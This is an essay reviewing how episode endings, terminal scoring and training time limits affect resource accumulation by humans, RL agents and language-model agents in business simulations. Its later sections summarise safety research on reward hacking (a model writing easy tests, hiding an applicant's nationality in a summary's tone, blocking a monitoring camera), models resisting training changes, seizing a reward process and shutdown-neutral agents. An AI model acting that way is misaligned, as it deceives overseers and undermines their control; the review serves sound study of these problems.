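|---|---|
| Exactly 22 rounds | 41.8% |
| At least 22 rounds, with no further information | 51.1% |
| At least 22 rounds, then a 1/6 chance of continuing | 60.0% |
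| At least 22 rounds, then a 5/6 chance of continuing | 61.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though with ten pairs per condition the experiment could have missed a sizable effect. Cooperation dropped significantly at the end only in the group that knew the exact length, and only in the last three rounds. The chance of continuing made almost no difference, although in theory only the higher chance can sustain cooperation.

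A later version of the study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2011), suggests that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction affects their play. This would help explain why the results differ from Dal Bó's, whose participants played many games under each rule. A language-model agent that starts every episode without memory is more like Normann and Wallace's participants.

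Noussair and Matheny tested saving instead of cooperation. Their participants managed a capital stock much like the sown field, with diminishing returns and nearly logarithmic reward. Each participant played 23 simulated lifetimes. In one condition, a lifetime had a 10% chance of ending after each round. In another, it lasted exactly ten rounds, rewards shrank by 10% a round, and the experimenters paid participants for leftover capital what the best plan would have earned from it. The same plan was best in both conditions, and it built the stock from 3 units toward 14.

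Most participants saved too little under both rules, and their stocks after round 10 did not differ significantly. The comparison covers only 11 people under the random ending and 12 under the fixed one, in a single lifetime, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people saved too little only because they feared a sudden ending, since participants with a fixed ending faced no such risk. When Noussair and Matheny changed the production technology so that returns diminished faster, participants tended to save too much.

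Participants sometimes consumed as much as they could in a single round, which Noussair and Matheny call a binge. The random ending may have made binges more common at first. In the first five paid lifetimes, binges occurred in 39 of 55 cases under the random ending and 15 of 60 under the fixed one. In the last five, the counts were 12 of 55 and 10 of 60. These counts are not strictly comparable, because random lifetimes varied in length. Some participants may have been trying to guess when a lifetime would end and spend everything just before.

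### How language models respond

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports a repeat of Dal Bó's experiment with six language models, all since replaced by newer ones. The models played against one another under instructions closely based on the originals. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, and the last column is a simple average for the five models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

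| Ending | People | All six models | Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 0 | 9.2 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| One known round | 10.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 |
| Random, δ = 1/2 | 27.4 | 38.4 | 29.4 |
| Two known rounds | 10.1 | 21.4 | 20.6 |
| Random, δ = 3/4 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| Four known rounds | 21.4 | 24.0 | 22.7 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models responded to the mention of future rounds but not to how likely those rounds were. A game with δ at 0 lasts one round, so it gives a player the same incentives as a game known to last one round, but the models cooperated about twice as often in the δ = 0 game. Raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4 increased cooperation among people but not among the models.

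Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounts for much of this pattern. It cooperated at least 98.7% of the time in every random condition, but no more than 37.5% with a known length. The other models together cooperated almost equally often with δ at 3/4 and with four known rounds. Most of the remaining gaps come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less with δ at 3/4 than with four known rounds. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly cooperated. The pooled result therefore describes the two Claude models better than language models in general.

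Another difficulty is that the instructions described each model as a UCLA undergraduate taking part in a research project. A model may therefore have imitated a student or recalled the published study instead of working out its own incentives.

At least one model from the same period did respond to the probability of the game ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and simple programs such as tit-for-tat. The prompt gave the chance that the game would end after each round. With the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when this chance is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

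| Chance of stopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation fell, as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o-mini's rose when each round was very likely to be the last. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and successful players multiplied between phases, so the models did not face the same opponents throughout. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o-mini died out after two of the five phases and made only 194 choices. Gemini's fall is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the smaller difference between the 10% and 25% tournaments is less certain.

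The models also wrote a short explanation for each move. In a sample from the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 146 of 148 explanations. In the 25% tournament, it cooperated 62.5% of the time when it mentioned the length and 81.6% when it did not. Thinking about the ending may have changed its choices, or it may have mentioned the ending to justify a defection it had already chosen. In one explanation, GPT-4o-mini gave the correct 75% chance of stopping but failed to use it, and chose to cooperate to build trust.

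*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) covers newer models and corrects the first version of the same study. That version described a prisoner's dilemma with a random length between 7 and 15 rounds and an upper limit that the players knew. Under those rules, unravelling should lead selfish players to defect from the start, so cooperation would depart from theory. But every game actually lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the theoretical prediction did not apply because the prompt gave the current round number but no information about the ending.

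The seven models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated in 89% to 95% of their valid responses through round 15. They may have expected the game to continue, or cooperated without considering its length. The prompt gave no continuation probability, so the result can't show whether these newer models would respond to one.

The original records also contained a false end-game effect. A limit on response length caused some models to return empty answers, which the software recorded as defections. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 choices recorded for Kimi K2. With these errors included, cooperation appeared to fall to 76% in the later rounds. Among valid responses, it stayed close to 90%.

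## How the final score prices what is left over

A random ending removes the known last step, but it also makes some runs much longer than others. An experimenter who needs runs of equal length can instead keep the known ending and reward the agent for whatever it still holds. This reward is the *terminal value*. If it equals what the agent's holdings would have earned had the episode continued, the agent has no reason to change its behavior as the end approaches. Noussair and Matheny did this in their ten-round condition by paying participants for leftover capital.

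### The right price in the grain store

With logarithmic reward and γ at 0.95, an agent in an endless grain store spends 5% of its stock at every step. Its continuation value is 20 × ln(W) plus a constant. Now suppose the episode stops at a known step, and the experimenter then pays *K* times the logarithm of the stock the agent would have carried into the next step. At the last step the agent maximizes

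ln(c) + 0.95 × K × ln(g × (W − c)),

which gives

c = W/(1 + 0.95K).

If *K* is 20, the agent spends 5% in the last step, as it would in the endless episode. If *K* is 0, it spends everything, and if *K* is 100, it spends about 1%. *K* also affects earlier steps: with *n* steps left, the agent spends the share 1/(20 + 0.95ⁿ × (K − 20)).

| Steps left | K = 0 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
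| 50 | 5.4% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 1.0% |

Small differences in these shares add up. In a 50-step episode that starts with 100 units and a growth factor of 1.1, the agent finishes with nothing if *K* is 0, about 903 units if *K* is 20 and about 3,450 if *K* is 100.

The experimenter can leave the constant (about −43 here) out of the continuation value only if the agent cannot control when the episode ends. Without the constant, an agent holding 100 units would collect 92 by stopping immediately but only 90 by playing one more step and then stopping. With the constant, both choices are worth about 49.

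Under linear reward, small errors in the reward for leftover units matter more. If the experimenter gives a reward of *p* for each leftover unit, a unit kept at the last step is worth γgp, compared with 1 for a unit eaten. The agent therefore keeps everything if *p* is above 1/(γg) and nothing if *p* is below it. With γ at 0.95 and *g* at 1.1, the threshold is about 0.957.

### Forced liquidation and overinvestment

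If the final score undervalues leftovers, the agent has to liquidate things it would have kept in a continuing world. Overvaluing them leads it to overinvest in stock that could never have earned as much as the score it adds at the end.

The machine example shows what happens when the final score values leftover resources too low or too high. At γ = 0.95, a machine that runs forever is worth 20 units at the first step after the end, or 19 at the last step. If the experimenter credits the agent with this value, buying the machine for 12 units at the last step gains 7, the same as at any earlier step. If the machine counts for nothing, the same purchase loses 12. If the experimenter credits 40, the agent would profit from buying a machine for 30, even though its discounted output is worth only 19.

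To value leftover resources correctly, the experimenter first has to solve the version of the problem that never ends. That is easy for a grain store but not for a simulated company with rivals, customers and research projects, so designers of business simulations use simpler accounting rules instead.

### How business simulations count leftovers

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language-model agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, then scored them on net worth, counting unsold goods at their wholesale price. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI benchmarks, the headline score in Vending-Bench 2 is the money balance at the end of a simulated year, so unsold goods no longer count.

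*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) also counts only cash. Its agents start a subscription-software company with $1 million and run it for 500 days. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies in one market for 500 days and scores each on its final cash plus the salvage value of its unsold stock. Factory capacity, product knowledge, customer goodwill and unfinished projects add nothing to the score.

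These rules give different answers to whether an agent should buy one more unit near the end. In CEO Arena, the cheapest product costs $26, sells for $40 at the initial price and has a salvage value of $8. If the agent will sell the unit in time with probability *q*, and the score counts an unsold unit at *v* dollars, buying it changes the expected score by

40q + v(1 − q) − 26,

ignoring small storage costs.

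| How the score counts an unsold unit | v | Buying pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $0 | 65% |
| Salvage value | $8 | 56% |
| Wholesale cost | $26 | 0% |

Wholesale cost is a reasonable value for stock that a continuing business would soon sell. It is too high for stock that would take years to sell, because each additional unit should have a lower terminal value, while the accounting value per unit stays the same.

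In the best Vending-Bench run by net worth, the agent built up its stock of goods instead of its cash. Backlund and Petersson regard this as partly mismanagement, because the agent kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. The scoring rule neither rewarded nor penalized holding goods instead of cash, since $100 of goods counted as $100. Only one of the ten runs by the two strongest models finished with more than $500 in cash, and it was a different run, so another run would have ranked first if only cash had counted.

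*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the most complicated rule. It introduces EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent manages a lending company's finances for 132 months. The score is five times the last twelve months' revenue, plus cash, minus $5,000 for each use of an information tool, but it is zero if cash ever falls below zero.

The revenue multiple is meant to value the company's future, but it abruptly changes the agent's incentives in the final year. Before costs, a dollar of revenue received in the last twelve months adds $6 to the score, compared with $1 for a dollar received thirteen months before the end. An agent that could buy revenue at a loss would therefore have a reason to do so in the final year. EnterpriseArena limits the agent's ability to exploit this because each month it can only reconcile the accounts, raise money or wait.

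Borrowing is a more serious problem because the formula doesn't subtract outstanding debt. A loan that arrives just before the end raises the score by its full amount, although a continuing company would have to repay it. Two finance professionals who played the simulation finished with an average of $136.7 million in cash, about 90% of their average score, after raising $207.1 million from investors and lenders. A high score can therefore largely reflect outside money, even when there is no sign that the player borrowed to exploit the ending. These two built up most of their cash in the first 20 months to survive a downturn. Han and colleagues found that only 16% of the language models' runs lasted all 132 months, so there is little evidence about how models behave near the end.

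### What the agents did in the final weeks

CEO Arena has the clearest example of an agent running down its stock. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set all its reorder targets to zero on day 490, starting the next day. Deliveries take 5 to 10 days, so anything ordered on day 491 would have arrived between days 496 and 501, leaving little or no time to sell it. Over the last ten days the company bought nothing, took in $39,775 and paid $5,840 in costs. It finished with 53 unsold units worth $817 in salvage.

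Yan and colleagues chose this case after seeing the results, so it may not be typical. But the average leftover stock suggests that it is not a fluke. Across 24 runs, GPT-6 Astra finished with stock worth $1,090 on average, while a simple program that kept its reorder targets fixed finished with $4,000.

An agent can end with a large leftover stock for reasons other than ignoring the ending. On day 105 of one run, the model Doubao Seed 1.8 set reorder targets of 10,000 units for two products. It spent $469,372 the next day and went bankrupt on day 110, with stock worth $151,610 in salvage. This run accounts for about half of the model's average leftover stock.

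The agents in CEO Arena also had instructions to compare an investment's payback with the days remaining, and a warning that capacity and projects would have no value at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, applied this advice early. On day 231 of one run, it wrote in its notes, "Don't keep unused capacity just for terminal value", and reduced its capacity. The results show that some models can use information about the ending, but not that they would have taken the ending into account without this advice.

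The three models that finished CEO-Bench above their starting cash differed widely in how long they kept their customers. In their best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 lost its last ones around the middle of the run, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 kept customers into the final week.

Only cash counts toward the final score, so customers are worth nothing after day 500. They pay every 30 days, so a customer who pays on day 475 will not pay again before the end. An agent therefore has little reason to keep spending on customers who have already made their last payment. But GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420, and the ending alone doesn't explain this, because a customer at that point could still pay two or three more times. Rivals steadily raise customers' expectations in this simulation, so keeping them may have cost more than they paid,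 or the model may have given up too soon. Its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, which makes it less likely that the model timed its exit carefully.

Claude Fable 5 left better evidence of planning for the end of the run. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast its cash week by week until then. The program tracked which customers would pay each week and cut weekly operations spending from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. In its central scenario, about 85% of customers due to renew would stay, so the planned cut was much steeper than the expected loss of customers.

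The program also moved everyone to a cheaper service tier for one week, when only 325 customers were due to renew, and assumed that just 8% of them would stay. It estimated that this would save roughly $130,000 in computing costs and put about $52,000 of payments at risk. In a continuing business, the damage to customer satisfaction could cost far more in later renewals, but the episode was so close to its end that few of those renewals would count toward the final score.

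The same forecast suggests that keeping customers no longer mattered much. Claude Fable 5 already held $12.59 million. The central scenario ended with $12.60 million, and the average across scenarios was slightly below the current balance. Keeping customers in the last weeks hardly affects the score, so whether an agent does so is weak evidence of how well it plans.

### What a fair test of the horizon would need

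Chen and colleagues also shortened CEO-Bench to 50 days, and no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. Some models may have kept investing when too little time remained to recover the money, while others may have managed badly at any horizon. Final cash does not show which explanation applies. Even in Claude Fable 5's best full-length run, its cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30, before it finished with $12.6 million.

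A better comparison would use spending instead of final cash. If an agent spends as much on research and advertising in the first weeks of a 50-day run as it does in the same weeks of a 500-day run, it is probably ignoring the horizon. The experimenter would need to keep the market and instructions the same and repeat each version enough times to distinguish a change in behavior from chance.

Yan and colleagues recalculated every CEO Arena score without salvage value, and all nine competitors kept their ranks. So the ranking doesn't depend on how the score counts leftover stock, given the decisions the agents had already made. But the agents might have made different decisions if they had known that leftover stock was worthless, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that testing a different reward or horizon would require new runs.

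### Accumulating because the score requires it

CEO Arena gave its agents a single objective, to maximize final cash and stock value, so an agent that finishes with a large balance has followed its instructions. Cash also protects the company against bankruptcy, but here it is mainly the score rather than a means to other goals, which is the role theories of power-seeking give to resources.

These simulations therefore measure an agent's ability to gather resources much better than its inclination to do so. Ability also matters for safety because, as Backlund and Petersson point out, an AI system would need to acquire capital in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios. The simulations can also show which methods an agent chooses, such as cheating its suppliers for a higher balance, even though it was told to make money. In a talk summarized by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Andon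 Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, described building in incentives to see whether misbehavior emerges without prompting.

To test whether an agent is inclined to accumulate money, an experimenter could score something else, such as the number of orders a company fills, and tell the agent that leftover cash counts for nothing, so that cash is useful only for filling orders. If the agent turned down orders it could afford to fill and ended with a large balance, its instructions would be less able to explain that behavior. The experimenter would still have to check that the agent knew the run was ending.

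### Carrying stock into the next episode

An experimenter can use *carry-over* instead of giving leftover resources a value in the final score. Whatever remains at the end of one episode then becomes the starting stock of the next. This gives the agent a reason to save only if it cares about later episodes. In Downes and colleagues' study, for example, reserves persisted from one period to the next but had no use after the last.

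Carry-over can therefore test how far ahead an agent cares about reward. Suppose an agent plays five ten-step episodes in the grain store, with logarithmic reward and no discounting. If it cares about the total over all five, it faces a single 50-step problem. At the last step of the first episode, 41 steps remain, including the present one, so it spends about 2.4% of its stock. An agent that cares only about the current episode spends all of it. Both agents finish the fifth episode, the known end of the problem, with nothing left.

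Under logarithmic reward, the result is the same even if the agent can carry over only half its stock. The loss reduces every later reward by a constant that doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so it cancels out much as the growth factor does. Under linear reward, the loss matters. If *g* is 1.1, the agent doesn't discount and nothing is lost at the boundary, a unit kept at the end of one episode can grow for ten steps to about 2.59 units before the agent eats it at the end of the next. Saving is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 39% of the stock survives the boundary.

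An experimenter using carry-over can't treat the episodes as independent observations, since a good first episode gives the agent more resources at the start of the second. The agent also needs to know that its stock carries over. Otherwise, if it empties its stock at the end of the first episode, the experimenter can't tell whether it didn't care about the second or didn't know the rule.

### Measuring before the ending matters

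An experimenter can also leave the ending unchanged and measure only the steps far enough before it. In the discounted grain store with γ at 0.95, an agent whose leftovers add nothing to its score stays within a tenth of the endless policy's 5% as long as at least 47 steps remain. If the experimenter overvalues the leftovers with a *K* of 100, at least 70 steps must remain. The undiscounted grain store has no turnpike, so it has no such steps to measure.

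In CEO Arena, a richer environment, the window depends on the resource. Restocking decisions remain informative until roughly the last two weeks, because goods arrive within ten days. New capacity takes longer to pay off. The smallest expansion costs $12,000, takes 21 days to build and adds $130 a day in running costs. It lets the company handle 30 more units a day. If the company filled that capacity with the cheapest product, at a profit of $14 a unit before running costs, it would clear $290 a day and recover the $12,000 in 42 days. To break even, it would have to order the expansion by about day 437, or earlier if it couldn't sell every unit.

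The largest research projects take a median of 150 days, so one started on day 350 has only an even chance of finishing before the run ends. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent invests in research should look well before then, because an agent that starts no new projects after day 350 may simply have worked out that they probably wouldn't finish in time.

The experimenter must also keep the measurement window separate from the score. If the agent learns that only its results up to day 300 count, day 300 becomes the new ending, and the agent has the same reason to run down its stock before then.

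## How time limits and episode boundaries in training shape what agents save for

A scoring rule determines the value of leftover resources for an agent that already knows how to plan. But while an agent is still learning, its training algorithm has to estimate the value of each episode's last state. If that estimate is wrong, the agent can learn to save too little or too much, even if every reward is correct.

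### True ends and truncation

An episode can stop because the task is over, as when a chess game ends at checkmate and no later move can earn anything. The experimenter can also cut an episode off, usually with a time limit, which is called *truncation*. Developers who train a robot to walk may reset it every few hundred steps so that it practices from many starting positions, even though they want it to keep walking indefinitely.

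Many algorithms learn by *bootstrapping*, which means that they update the estimated value of one state using the estimated value of the next. After a step with reward *r*, the algorithm moves its estimate for the state the agent has just left toward a target:

at a true end, target = r

otherwise, target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state).

The second rule applies to a truncated episode because the robot could have kept walking. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) showed what goes wrong when an algorithm applies the first rule to both kinds of ending, and called the correction *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

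The machine, which costs 12 units and yields 1 at each later step, shows the effect on investment. Suppose developers want an agent for an endless world with γ at 0.95, but cut every training episode after 30 steps. An agent that buys at the first step owns the machine for 29 steps. If the algorithm treats the cut as a true end and the agent cannot see the clock, one update in 29 counts the machine's future output as zero. The estimated value of owning the machine settles at

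1/(1 − 0.95 × 28/29) ≈ 12.1,

although the correct figure is 20. One step of discounting reduces 12.1 to 11.5, which is less than the price.

| How training handles the cut | When the agent buys the machine |
|---|---|
| As a true end, with no clock | Never |
| As a true end, with the remaining steps visible | At steps 1 to 10 |
| As a truncation, with bootstrapping | At any step |

The second policy is right if the task really lasts 30 steps, and the third is right if the limit exists only for the developers' convenience. The first is wrong in both cases. Without a clock, the agent cannot tell step 2 from step 29, so it learns as if any step might be the last. Pardo and colleagues point out that this apparent risk depends on the agent's behavior. An agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of *T* steps has a 1/*T* chance per step of the episode ending there, while one that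 always leaves at once has none.

### What agents learned under time limits

The simplest of Pardo and colleagues' test problems has two states. In the first, the agent can stay and receive nothing, or jump to the second and receive a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where every further step gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to jump on the last step of the episode, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this plan, so its best option is never to jump.

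In another test, an agent had three steps to reach one of two goals on a grid, worth 50 and 20, with a penalty of 1 for each move. An agent trained with the remaining time visible went to the closest goal when it could get there in time and otherwise stayed still. An agent trained without that information always set off for the closest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping headed for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid, which is the best policy if the episode never ends.

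Pardo and colleagues then trained agents on 19 simulated robot-control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved performance on several tasks. The benefit was greatest when γ was 1, where agents without this input often failed badly. On a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward, the agent with the time input learned to throw itself forward just before the limit and fall, which added a little distance. Balance is a resource for this robot, and the agent used it up when it was no longer needed. When γ was 1, the agent without the time input learned to stand still and collect the small reward for staying upright.

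Partial-episode bootstrapping had the opposite effect. With it, the hopping robot trained in episodes of a few hundred steps but could continue for at least a million, or about two hours. In another task, which had no natural end, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. It trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually just long enough to reach one target. In tests lasting 1,000 steps, it reached far more targets with bootstrapping than without.

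An agent's readiness to use up a resource at the end of an episode can therefore come from a detail of the training code. Two hopping robots with the same body, reward and time limit may differ only in how the algorithm handled the cutoff at the time limit, and one will fall at step 300 while the other keeps its balance. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents without an explicit clock sometimes do well anyway, because something they can observe, such as the distance traveled, indicates roughly how much time has passed. If the limit never changes, the agent can infer from this how much time is left.

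For years, Gym, the standard toolkit for reinforcement learning environments, made this mistake easy by returning a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending. It recorded the reason separately, but many users ignored it. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a popular learning algorithm handled the difference correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. From version 0.26, Gym and its successor Gymnasium have returned separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals. The developers chose a change that would break old code, because code that still ran would have kept the error. If a time limit is part of the task, they count it as termination and advise users to show the agent how much time remains.

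### Episodes in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an episode is usually one attempt at a task. The model writes an answer or takes a series of turns with tools, and then receives a score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, and that in many setups the only reward comes at the end. When both are true, the total reward equals the final score, whether the attempt took a hundred tokens or ten thousand.

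This gives a model reason to prepare within the attempt. Writing tests or taking notes earns no reward directly, but with γ at 1, any preparation that raises the chance of success is worthwhile. If γ is 0.99 per turn, five turns of preparation reduce the final reward by about 5%, so they are worthwhile only if they raise a 60% chance of success to more than 63%.

Some researchers use discounting to make models more concise. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policies have the highest chance of answering correctly and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest answers on average. In experiments on math problems, discounting made answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. *ProCredit* (2026) describes a drawback for agents that work over many turns. Discounting gives less credit to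 the longer of two successful attempts, and it shortened attempts at every level of difficulty.

How close the discount factor γ needs to be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose a model can give a 500-token answer that is right 60% of the time or a 2,000-token answer that is right 90% of the time. At γ = 0.9999 per token, the longer answer has the higher expected discounted reward, 0.74 against 0.57. At γ = 0.999, the shorter answer does, 0.36 against 0.12. This may be why *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that performance fell when the discount factor on the correctness reward was too low.

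Language-model training also has time limits, usually in tokens or turns. If the algorithm learns directly from the final score, it doesn't estimate the last state's value, so it can't get that estimate wrong. But the developers still have to decide what reward to give an unfinished attempt. If they give it zero, the limit acts as a true end, and the agent gets no credit for work that would have earned a reward one turn later.

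### The period over which training rewards consequences

Files and memory can carry the effects of an attempt past its end. In Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day run, an agent once stopped watching a job before it had finished, leaving a machine idle. A rule against this was then added to the agent's instructions, which affected later sessions without changing the model's weights. The surrounding software also did not let a session of the main agent end until the agent had saved its state. Saving for the next session was therefore at least partly built into the software, so it is weak evidence about what the model would do by itself.

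Suppose developers train a model with files that persist from one attempt to the next. If they update the model on each attempt using only that attempt's score, training gives no direct credit for notes that help later attempts. If they instead score ten attempts as a unit and credit every action with the total, training does give direct credit for those notes. The incentivized episode is the period whose consequences count in training, and it is ten times as long in the second case, even though the files are the same.

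Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, warns that developers can easily misjudge how far ahead training rewards a model for thinking. In the usual design of a language model, computation at one token can also improve the prediction of later ones, and training rewards that too. A developer who treats the prediction of a single token as an episode might miss this and conclude that training never rewards the model for thinking further ahead.

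A model may also come to care about consequences beyond the incentivized episode. Carlsmith argues that goals do not come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes might learn to want the problem solved, even if that happens after the five minutes are up. But training penalizes such a goal whenever it reduces the current score. If the model spent its five minutes writing a public appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century, it would fail the task.

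Developers can look for long-term goals by offering the model less reward now in exchange for more of what it wants after the episode. If the model accepts, they can train against that choice. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training, because after that a model with long-term goals might refuse the trade to avoid being changed. The same problem affects the carry-over test in the grain store. An agent that eats everything at the end of an episode may not care about the next one, or it may have recognized the test and decided that eating was the safer choice. The second explanation matters mainly for models that know a good deal about their own training.

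### Incentives that leak across episodes

Even an algorithm that ignores all future reward can produce agents that invest in the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 at the current step and raises it by 1 at the next. They set the discount factor γ to 0, which in effect made each step its own episode, so a learner that ignored the future would always defect.

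A basic algorithm called REINFORCE passed the test because its agents almost never learned to cooperate. Agents often learned to cooperate, and so failed, when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has been cooperating starts each step with a bonus from the previous step, so it tends to score better and get copied. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

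Selection over a longer period only partly explains the failures, because agents failed even when copying took place after every step. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step ago, so cooperation and high reward tend to occur together, and an algorithm can treat that correlation as an effect of the current action. This also happened without a population when Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, settled at 80 to 90% cooperation in three of five runs with the discount factor γ at 0.

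Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the return on a learner's investment goes to whichever learner arrives next. This brought cooperation close to the level of the basic algorithm, though cooperation still reached 20% with a small population and copying after every step. The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

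These learners are tiny (the REINFORCE learner has a single adjustable number), so their failure rates are not evidence about language models. The failures do show that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee a short incentivized episode. Researchers apply a similar kind of selection when they repeatedly train models, compare them and keep the best, although Carlsmith expects its influence to be weak compared with that of ordinary training updates.

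### An agent whose world ends when the door opens

If agents gather resources because they expect to use them later, developers might prevent this by removing the opportunity for later use. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) developed a version of this idea, called BoMAI, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who communicates with it by text. It tries to maximize only the reward from the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the software gives zero reward for all remaining steps and ends the episode before the door opens.

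Anything the agent might arrange outside the room can therefore happen only after its last reward. Money, allies or computing power there would be as useless to it as grain left in the store after the final step. The agent still has reason to gather resources that help it earn reward inside the room during the episode.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent starts with a set of possible world models that includes the true one. That set would have to be too large for anyone to run the agent in practice.

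The agent must also learn that outside events cannot affect its reward. Otherwise, it might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. If so, it could gain by persuading the operator to have someone alter that number later. The researchers therefore give the agent an initial preference for models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. They show that, under a further assumption, the agent eventually sees no benefit in influencing the outside world.

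The main weakness is that the agent learns this only eventually, and it could do harm before then. An earlier version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), offers only informal arguments about that period. The argument also depends on the room. As Carlsmith notes, a model that cares only about reward within the episode may still try to seize control of the process that provides it. An agent with internet access and a day to work could have time to try, so shortening its horizon would not by itself make it safe.

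### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A completely short-sighted agent would be of little use for long tasks. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed getting the foresight from an overseer instead. The algorithm trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing what the action leads to.

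In the machine economy, the agent would buy only if the overseer's approval outweighed the price of 12 units. An overseer who understood the machine might score its future output at 19, and the agent would learn to buy. If the agent found a clever investment the overseer did not understand, it would get no approval and would not learn to make it. The approval score works like a terminal value applied after every action, and is just as hard to set correctly.

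Farquhar and colleagues were mainly concerned with *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Some hacks are investments, because an early step that earns little makes a later step pay more. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

| Environment | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
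| Writing tests, then code to pass them | Write tests that are easy to pass | Write better tests and code that works better |
| Summarizing a loan application, then deciding on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone | Decide without using nationality |
| Pushing a box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera with one box, then score with both | Score with one box |

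The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and had only two steps per episode. In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent trained with MONA therefore scored lower, at about the best level possible without using nationality. In the box task, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the algorithm looked. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but also helped it succeed when the approval scores were unreliable.

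The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval score. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, and the agent again learned to signal nationality. The method also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as persuading the overseer that a useless action is valuable.

The main objection is that this method lowers performance, which Farquhar and colleagues accept. An agent trained this way is unlikely to discover a strategy as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert observers at first took for a mistake. Farquhar's team did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehavior. The method also removes only the incentive that training provides. A model could still pursue long-term plans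 because of goals it acquired elsewhere, and an overseer who consistently rewards actions that seem good for the long term might teach it to care about the long term.

### Agents that do not mind how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing an agent's preferences about how long it runs, without changing its horizon. Such an agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It prefers collecting three coins in ten steps to collecting two in ten steps, but has no preference between either of these and any trajectory that lasts fifty steps.

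Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an attempt by Cullen, Thornley and colleagues to train agents of this kind. Their agents collected coins on small grids, where they could press a button to delay shutdown. The training reward encouraged two things. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given how long its run turns out to be. *Neutrality* is highest when the agent makes every possible length equally likely:

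Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length).

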